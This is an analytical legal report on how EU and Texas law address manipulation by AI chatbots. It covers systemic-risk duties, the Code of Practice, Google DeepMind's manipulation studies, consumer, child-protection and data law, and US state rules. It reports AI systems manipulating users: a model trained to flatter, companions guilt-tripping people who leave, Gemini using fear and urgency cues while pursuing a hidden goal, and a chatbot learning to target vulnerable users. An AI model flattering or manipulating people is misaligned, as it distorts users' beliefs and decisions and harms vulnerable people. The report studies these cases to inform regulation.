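A single failure would probably count as incidental if the provider had tested long conversations with simulated delusional users before release, corrected the flattery it found and kept watching for new cases.

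## Manipulation as a systemic risk of general-purpose models

Article 5 does not itself require providers to test long conversations before release, but the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models requires providers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*. Most of the large Western developers have agreed to treat manipulation as one of these risks.

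### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, to train it. Smaller models have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

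The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that companies build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Harm to a single user would not normally meet this definition, even if the harm was severe.

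### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) (the Code), drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a model in this class must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may conclude that its model poses little risk of manipulation, but only after doing the analysis.

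The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign because it disagreed with Europe's general approach to AI and thought the Code would hold back innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

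Meta must still comply with the Act. If its models carry systemic risk, it must assess and mitigate that risk and show by means other than the Code that it has done so. But the Code's definition of manipulation does not bind Meta, so it could try to define the risk more narrowly. It could hardly exclude manipulation, since Article 3(65) covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to society.

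### The Code's definition and the ban compared

The Code describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The drafters were particularly concerned about conversations with many turns and about influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

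| Element | Manipulation ban | Harmful manipulation in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system, such as ChatGPT | A model with systemic risk, such as the one beneath ChatGPT |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting |
| Target | A person or a group | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Intent | The objective or the effect of distorting behaviour | "Strategic" distortion |
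| What changes | Behaviour, through an impaired decision | Behaviour or beliefs |
| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | No separate threshold |
| Consequence | Prohibition | Duty to keep the risk at an acceptable level |

The Code differs most from Article 5 in its treatment of persuasion. Article 5 does not prohibit lawful persuasion, however effective, but signatories to the Code have to consider it because somebody could use a model that argues well to mislead a whole electorate. The word "distortion" presumably excludes an honest public health campaign, but the Code does not define where distortion begins. Such vagueness is tolerable in a company's risk assessment but would be much less so in a prohibition.

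The Code also covers the risk that a model changes people's beliefs, even if they never act on them. It would apply, for example, if a model convinced millions of people that an election had been rigged. Under the ban, an authority would still need to show a distorted decision and significant harm.

The ban is probably broader than the Code's definition on intent, because an effect is enough for the ban's distortion element. The Code's word "strategic" suggests a plan, which could belong to a government that runs a propaganda campaign or perhaps to a model that pursues an aim of its own. Sycophancy usually involves no plan, so a chatbot that flatters everyone because its training rewarded approval may distort beliefs on a huge scale without fitting the Code's definition very well.

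The reference to high-stakes decision-makers means that the number of people misled is not always decisive. A finance minister who relies on a chatbot while preparing a budget is only one user, but misleading her could affect a whole country.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) called the category too abstract to act on and asked for it to name concrete threats, such as attempts to suppress votes. This criticism is fair, because two companies could test for quite different things and both say they had followed the definition. The Partnership also objected that risks to democracy appear only under harmful manipulation. That is not quite accurate, because the Code separately lists "democratic processes" among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for further risks.

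### What a signatory must do

A developer that is about to release a new model with systemic risk has to work through five stages:

1. *Identify the risk.* The developer writes scenarios for how manipulation could happen. One might involve a political group that runs ten thousand fake personas before an election.
2. *Model and evaluate it.* The developer gathers outside evidence, such as incident data, maps the steps that lead to harm, and tests both what the model can do and what it tends to do. Testers must try at least as hard as a likely misuser to bring out the capability. The developer then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
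3. *Set acceptance tiers.* Each tier must be measurable and rest on the model's capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For risks outside the four named ones, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For manipulation it may not. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something.
4. *Mitigate.* If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not simply proceed. It can clean the training data, filter replies, retrain the model or limit access, and it must then assess the risk again.
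5. *Report.* Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision. The report includes the model's standing instructions, the test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies only have to publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

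Independent outsiders must normally also test the model, but the Code exempts models that are no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4o was released early enough, but whether its record of flattery would disqualify it as a reference for manipulation depends on whether sycophancy counts as harmful manipulation.

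Monitoring continues after release through methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support risk assessments. Such data should be especially useful for assessing manipulation, because dependence may develop over months and few laboratory tests last that long.

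This work could also affect a case under Article 5. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, including day-to-day "risk ownership". A company with a responsible executive and records of worrying test results could not easily argue that nobody had foreseen the harm.

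### Google DeepMind's threshold

Measurable tiers are hard to define for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) tried in September 2025 by adding a "critical capability level" for manipulation to its rules on severe risks. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially" change what people think and do in certain high-stakes situations, and if additional harm "at severe scale" could reasonably result.

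The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change considerably. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The definition of the critical level gives no figure for "substantially" or "severe scale", so an outsider could not tell from a test score whether a model had reached it.

Google DeepMind's framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone exploits the model to cause harm. This leaves out chatbots that learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and misaligned models but not to manipulation. Under the framework, a model's manipulation risk is therefore acceptable as long as it stays below the severe level, though Google has other policies for lesser harms.

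The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower tier but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. This is a serious weakness in the case of manipulation, because so much depends on what the company decides to call substantial.

### Nine studies with 10,101 people

In *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Axios quoted a Google DeepMind representative as saying that the company's new manipulation tests included studies with human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes these studies in detail. Google DeepMind says in a 2026 post that the studies are the basis for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

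The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs whenever a system tries to get around a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that disadvantages them. Roughly speaking, the manipulation ban applies only when both occur.

The team recruited participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their position on a topic from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated their position again. A control group read one-sided information cards. Everyone else exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning them over to a policy. The researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative techniques with half of these people, and told it not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation.

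| Topic | What participants decided | How the researchers tested commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy | Signing a petition; donating part of a bonus | Both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs and petition signing more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions |
| Finance | How to split $1,000 between a stable and a risky fund | Consulting an adviser; investing a bonus | Both versions changed beliefs and investment more than the cards did; the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held |
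| Health | Which of two supplements to prefer | Consulting an adviser; giving up a bonus for a trial supply | The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences; the other version strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did |

To measure process harm, the team had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. If cues occurred independently in each reply, at least one would appear in 84% of five-reply conversations with the instructions (1 − 0.697^5) and 37% without them (1 − 0.912^5). Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

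The 8.8% figure is relevant to the dispute over "purposefully" because the model used these cues without being told to. But it was pursuing a hidden goal that an ordinary chatbot does not have, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Gemini uses such cues in response to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe. An appeal to fear can also be legitimate, as when a policy really is dangerous.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy studies, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with cues, yet the two versions of the chatbot were about equally effective. Comparing these versions is close to the legal test, which depends on what people would have decided without the technique. Comparing the chatbot with the cards is less useful for that purpose, since a chatbot may do better simply by answering questions. An authority that counted guilt trips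 in a chatbot's replies would have evidence of a technique, but could not infer from the count that anyone's decision had changed.

The studies cannot show significant harm either, because inflicting it would be unethical. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations seeking donations, and explained this to participants afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured smaller effects, partly because minor harm to individuals may add up to major harm to society.

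The results also differed by country, with 22 of 24 statistical comparisons between India and the other two countries showing a significant difference. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a provider that relied on these results for its European risk assessment would have to explain why they applied there.

Tests without human participants cost less and avoid some of these problems, but they create others. DarkBench, one of the benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues review, checks a model's replies for patterns such as sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. It can be run on every new version of a model, but it cannot show whether these patterns would influence anyone. Simulated users allow longer conversations but may not behave like real people. In the Google DeepMind research, conversations with simulated participants contained more manipulative cues than those with human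 participants.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, dropping persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google DeepMind's rules, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. The revised version concentrated on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk also had to be measurable and either immediate or irreversible, among other criteria. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

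Those criteria make sense for preventing catastrophes, but they fit manipulation poorly because its harm usually builds slowly and is hard to measure. The alternative measures are also aimed largely at politics. Ten days after the change, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The old category would probably not have caught this, since a model can be sycophantic without being good at changing people's minds.

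By signing the Code that summer, OpenAI committed to assessing harmful manipulation and setting measurable tiers for any model covered by the safety and security chapter, regardless of what its own framework tracks.

### Harm that falls between the two routes

The ban and the systemic-risk duties overlap in some cases and leave others uncovered. The following examples are hypothetical:

| Case | Manipulation ban | Systemic-risk duties |
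|---|---|---|
| A leading model helps a government mislead millions of voters, with no violence or other serious consequence | Doubtful, for lack of significant harm | Yes |
| A sales bot on a small model lies to a family, which takes out a ruinous loan | Yes | No, because the model is below the threshold |
| A leading model persuades isolated users to stop taking their medicine | Yes, if an authority can prove every condition | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health |
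| A companion chatbot makes a woman feel guilty whenever she leaves, and she gives up most of her evenings | Probably not | No |

The woman in the last case has lost something of value, and the chatbot has treated her badly. But the harm to her is probably not significant enough for the ban to apply, and the loss of one person's evenings is not a systemic risk. Both conclusions would hold even if the companion ran on the most advanced model.

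The case for covering such harm is stronger if many users experience it. The Code lists public mental health among the examples signatories must consider when identifying further systemic risks. A provider that found widespread dependence among its users might have to treat it as one of those risks. The provider could then use acceptance criteria other than tiers, an option it does not have for harmful manipulation.

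It could also argue that dependence is not a systemic risk, since the risk must be *specific* to the most advanced capabilities and small models can be manipulative too. The chatbot that learned to target vulnerable simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues had only eight billion parameters. The AI Office could reply that advanced models manipulate more effectively and that their reach makes the harm far greater. But the Code treats reach as a contributing factor and still requires the link to advanced capabilities.

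In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting ask the Commission to apply the chapter's duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They explain that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the 10^25 threshold may soon capture hundreds of models. Limiting the duties this way would keep the regime manageable, but it would also leave more everyday manipulation outside it.

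Individual cases can still reach the AI Office through incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory has ten days to file a report after it learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in a person's death, and fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. A cluster of such reports could force the company to revise its risk assessment. The company would probably not report the case of the woman who gave up her evenings, because her harm is not serious enough.

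## Other EU law on manipulation by chatbots

The AI Act offers little protection to a woman who gives up her evenings because her companion chatbot makes her feel guilty about leaving. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" on manipulation and dependency. Other EU laws set lower thresholds, and none requires an authority to prove that manipulation caused a particular person significant harm. The table lists these laws roughly in order of how much protection they add for chatbot users.

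| Law | What an authority must prove | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A trader misled or pressured consumers in a way likely to change a decision about a product; for blacklisted practices, only the practice itself | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act | A trader broke a specific design rule, or ran an interface likely to manipulate consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |
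| KIDS Act | A chatbot open to minors simulates relationships in a way likely to create emotional dependency | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | OpenAI failed to assess or reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks | In force, but these duties reach ChatGPT only at the end of 2026 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | A company used personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without proper explanation | In force |
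| Article 50 of the AI Act | A provider did not ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine | Applies since August 2026 |

### Consumer law today

The 2005 directive, from which the AI Act took its test of material distortion, blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to get an immediate decision. A sales bot that invents a deadline therefore breaks the law even if the customer loses only thirty euros or recognises the lie. The words "in order to" could revive the argument about intent, but a false deadline has hardly any use other than to rush the customer.

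For practices not on the blacklist, an authority must show that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation, as with the sponsored hotel, can be misleading. Aggressive practices include *undue influence*, or exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. Authorities can consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Grief fits this description much better than it fits the AI Act's exploitation ban.

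The directive protects consumers' decisions about products. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats continued use of a service as a decision already covered under the interpretation that has developed over the years. If this is right, companion chatbots that guilt-trip users who say goodnight may already be breaking consumer law, even though saying goodnight does not look like a decision about a product. An authority could cite the experiment in which such replies made people stay longer, but it would still have to connect the results to the app in question.

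Consumer law has limits that the AI Act does not. It applies only to traders dealing with consumers, not to political campaigns. It also offers little protection to someone whose chatbot flattered them into quitting their job, because resigning, unlike renewing a chatbot subscription, is not a decision about a product.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal. The rules would apply twelve months after the final act enters into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) refers to a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

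The proposal keeps the substance of the directive and adds a chapter of nearly twenty new obligations. Breaching any of them would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not have to show that the breach was likely to change anyone's decision. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect consumers across the EU.

**The blacklist.** The list of practices that are always unfair would grow to 62 items, ten of them *dark patterns*, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, an Italian news report, set out the ten from a leaked draft. Six of them mostly concern prices, buttons and checkout pages:

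- making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up
- hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal
- wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative
- repeating scarcity warnings during payment
- preselecting extra products or quantities
- confusing people with double negatives

The other four could easily occur in a conversation. A chatbot can make false claims about a product's availability or popularity, present refusing an offer as the wrong choice, repeatedly press people to change a decision, or send a notification that falsely suggests somebody has contacted them. The repeated pressure resembles the companion apps' replies to a goodbye. Since the proposal expressly treats continued use as a commercial decision, a bot that asks three times whether the user really has to go may be breaking the rule, though a single "You're leaving already?" probably would not.

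A broader ban in Article 10 covers any online interface run in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". It is less clear whether a chatbot's own words are part of its interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including apps. Under that definition the words probably are part of the interface, because the conversation is most of what the user sees.

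**Addictive design.** *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The leaked draft particularly targeted chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

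Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that people come to resent, and fears that companies could use the switch to defend designs that are still manipulative.

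If only 5% of users ever change a setting, a feature will reach 95% of them if it is on by default and 5% if it is off. An off switch also suits autoplay better than it suits a companion chatbot's clinging tone. Autoplay is a separate function, but the tone runs through everything the companion writes, and the users most attached to the companion are the least likely to turn that tone off.

The think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the proposal, arguing that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could equally describe reading a gripping book. ITIF is right that "excessive" is vague. Its objection about the lack of a diagnosis is weaker, because consumer law has never required that the people harmed by a trader be ill, and an off switch is a mild remedy. There is also direct evidence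 that particular chatbot messages prolong use, which is a weaker claim than that they cause addiction.

**AI agents.** Article 26 concerns software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, the consumer would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. For example, an agent told to reorder coffee could not switch to a brand that pays its provider a commission without the consumer's confirmation.

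Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, considers these rules especially important. They may protect consumers less than they appear to, since labelling did little to make the chatbot's promotion less effective in the e-book experiment. The rules also would not cover a chatbot that recommends a hotel but cannot book it, because it is not an agent in this sense. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not apply to a bot that takes out loans.

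**Vulnerable consumers.** The proposal extends the directive's grounds of vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that merely being vulnerable would no longer be enough. Both have a point, since a recent bereavement or severe loneliness could count, but ordinary loneliness probably could not.

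The proposal also prohibits advertising that relies on profiling with sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such rule in the text. If a chatbot detects that a user is exhausted and uses that moment to sell her something, the practice could therefore be prohibited only under the general rules.

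Some critics ask whether the act is needed. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an argument, made before the proposal appeared, that existing laws already partly cover many of these practices. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design but replies that this has not stopped it, because regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case. That reply is the best argument for the blacklist, but it applies less to Article 17, where the new duty is so light.

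### The proposed KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. On 17 September the Commission proposed one for children, the EU KIDS Act. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 of the Act would apply the same duties to "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" if minors can access them. A chatbot that accepts users from the age of 13 would probably be covered.

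Article 14 would require providers to do the following:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies need not do the monitoring
- not switch the chatbot on automatically or display it prominently inside social networks, video platforms or games

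An authority would not have to identify a dependent child, a prohibited technique or an impaired decision. This threshold is much lower than the exploitation ban's, and it suits harm that builds up through messages that each look innocent. In Roeingh's example, a companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there.

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors. The text of the Kids Act is less strict, because it does not ban emotional engagement. A provider would have to predict which kinds of warmth turn attachment into dependency. This is difficult, and the answer may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

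Roeingh sees another gap in that the article does not address how companies train their models, since training can produce an agreeable, human-like manner that nobody designed. This gap seems less serious, because the duty covers the system's behaviour, so a provider would have to correct a clingy chatbot whatever the cause. The rule on memory does involve a trade-off. Forgetting makes the relationship feel less continuous, but a chatbot that forgets overnight that a child has had suicidal thoughts is dangerous, and the safety exception will have to be wide enough to prevent that.

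The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the inclusion of both kinds of chatbot but calls for the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified. The KIDS Act is still a proposal. It would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act where the two overlap.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services, the first chatbot to be included. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

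The category matters because Article 25, the act's ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, applies only to online platforms. A platform stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, as Reddit does. A conversation with ChatGPT is normally private, so the definition fits it poorly. OpenAI therefore has the duties of a very large search engine without being subject to the ban on manipulative interfaces. A chatbot built into a social network may be covered by the ban, since it can form part of the platform's interface.

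This gap is narrower than it looks because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law would cover most manipulation by a commercial chatbot. Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by either of these, even for platforms. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would close much of the remaining gap by extending a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

The risk-assessment duties probably add more. OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including negative effects on minors, on users' physical and mental well-being and on elections. The act lists changes to a service's design and interface among the possible remedies. The Commission can therefore press OpenAI to make ChatGPT less manipulative without relying on Article 25. It would have to prove that OpenAI's assessment or remedies were inadequate, but not that the chatbot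 distorted anyone's decision. The Commission has already told TikTok to change a design it considers addictive or face heavy fines.

These duties also cover harm that other rules miss. For example, they cover political campaigns that use ChatGPT to mislead voters, because OpenAI has to examine effects on elections. Unlike the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the Digital Services Act does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so widespread emotional dependence could count even if a much smaller model could also cause it.

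There may be a dispute over how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT fits that definition when it looks up train times, but hardly when somebody talks to it about her marriage. OpenAI could argue that the duties apply only to the first use, which would exclude the conversations where manipulation is most likely. In May, CCDH (2026), a group that campaigns against online hate, proposed a simpler solution, which is to make "online chatbots" a separate category in the act's 2027 review. Most companion apps would still be too small for the heaviest duties.

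### Data protection and the Replika fine

The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The EU's data protection authorities interpret fairness as excluding uses of data that are unjustifiably harmful, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. If a chatbot remembers that a user is getting divorced and brings it up whenever she tries to cancel her subscription, that is probably unfair processing, and an authority would not have to show that she stayed because of it. If the chatbot infers that she is depressed, it is processing health data, for which the company usually needs her explicit consent.

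The best-known penalty against a companion chatbot did not rest on such an argument. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. It had blocked the app in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people, so the fine can easily look like a punishment for emotional manipulation. Its actual grounds were more ordinary:

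- Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing its users' data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors.

Each of these failings is much easier to prove than manipulation. The authority could read the privacy policy and try to register as a child, without having to analyse affectionate messages or find a user whose decisions the app had changed. Data protection law is therefore a practical way to act against a careless company, but the Replika decision offers little guidance on how a chatbot may influence a user's feelings once its operator complies with data protection law.

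### Why telling people it is a machine is not enough

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, at the latest when the conversation begins, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Commission's final guidelines on this duty, like those on Article 5, do not bind the courts. An authority has little to prove, because it can check compliance just by opening the chatbot.

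Deployers of emotion recognition systems have a related duty to tell the people exposed to them that the system is in use. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The duty therefore covers a voice assistant that detects sadness in someone's tone but not a chatbot that infers the same sadness from typed words, even though the two may respond in the same way.

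Disclosure counters one kind of deception, the false belief that the user is talking to a human. Most manipulation by chatbots does not depend on that belief. A user who reads the notice still does not learn that the chatbot's training rewarded long conversations, that a hotel paid for the recommendation, or that the praise for her business plan is worthless.

The notice also does not protect the provider legally, because under Recital 137 of the AI Act, complying with the transparency duties does not mean that a system is lawful under the Act or other laws. A chatbot can disclose that it is a machine at the start of every conversation and still breach the manipulation ban or consumer law a few messages later.

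## Manipulation bans outside the European Union

Legislatures outside the EU have also relied heavily on requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. By mid-2026, eleven US states required this disclosure for companion chatbots, and some of them also banned certain kinds of emotional pressure, mostly on children. Texas's ban on manipulation covers AI systems generally but applies only to intentional encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime. China went further and adopted rules against emotional manipulation that also protect adults.

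These laws differ on whether somebody must have intended the manipulation, whether it must cause harm, and whether they cover general-purpose chatbots at all.

### How Texas dropped the European wording

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, an early draft of the state's AI law, contained a manipulation ban that was not adopted. It copied Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act almost word for word, including "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour and the threshold of significant harm. Another section resembled the EU's exploitation ban, but it added race, religion and sex to the list of characteristics and did not require the harm to be significant.

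Lawmakers then replaced the draft with a new bill, HB 149. As introduced, it prohibited AI systems intentionally developed or deployed to incite self-harm, violence or crime. A separate section on informed decisions, which the enacted version omits, prohibited systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices as Texas consumer law defines them. The enacted version, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, has applied since 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm somebody else or engage in criminal activity.

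A commentary on Mondaq welcomed the change because it removed the "opaque concept" of subliminal techniques. The phrase is indeed unclear, as the dispute over its meaning in the EU shows. But the lawmakers removed much more than one phrase, as these hypothetical cases illustrate:

| Case | Draft HB 1709 | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| A sales bot invents a deadline, and customers take out ruinous loans | Covered | Not covered, because nobody aimed at self-harm, violence or crime |
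| A chatbot trained on user ratings learns to encourage suicidal users | Covered, if it impaired their decisions | Covered only if somebody intended the encouragement |
| An extremist group's chatbot openly urges attacks on a minority, and nobody is likely to obey | Not covered, because no significant harm is likely | Covered |

The last case shows that the enacted ban is wider in one respect, because the Texas attorney general does not have to prove a covert or deceptive technique, an impaired decision or any harm. But the ban no longer protects people's ability to decide as such, and it doesn't cover purely financial harm. The sales bot may still violate Texas's general law on deceptive trade practices, so the change matters most for manipulation that doesn't involve a sale.

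"Intentionally" also leaves much less room than the EU's "purposefully" for arguing that a system can have a manipulative aim of its own. The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that learned harmful behavior by accident. The attorney general might still infer intent if a company knew of a persistent pattern and did not correct it. Under the act's section on discrimination, unequal results alone do not prove intent, but the section on manipulation has no similar rule.

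Companies also have several defences. The act presumes that they used reasonable care, and a company is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way or if it discovers a violation through its own testing. In the EU, a worrying test result that a provider ignored could be some of the best evidence against it. The Texas rule on testing removes a reason to avoid looking for problems. Taken literally, it would also protect a company that found a problem and did nothing, though a court might well avoid that result.

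Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that a court considers incurable. The act has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each of 500 harmful conversations as an incurable violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. If it counted the chatbot as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, plus up to $40,000 for each day the violation continued.

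Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the act limits punishment to a few intentional harms but expands the state's powers to investigate. After a single complaint through its website, the attorney general's office can demand descriptions of a system's training data, outputs and safeguards, along with any metrics the company uses to evaluate the system's performance. These metrics might show whether the company was pursuing longer conversations or better ratings.

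The act's definition of an AI system is close to the EU's and has no exception for general-purpose products, so it covers ChatGPT. However, OpenAI is unlikely to have intended any of the three results the act forbids.

### When ChatGPT counts as a companion

Other states have regulated companion chatbots specifically. In May 2026, the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) counted seven such laws, including Connecticut's, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws by June: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the number as twelve but names the same eleven. Whether each law covers someone who uses ChatGPT as a friend depends on how it defines a companion.

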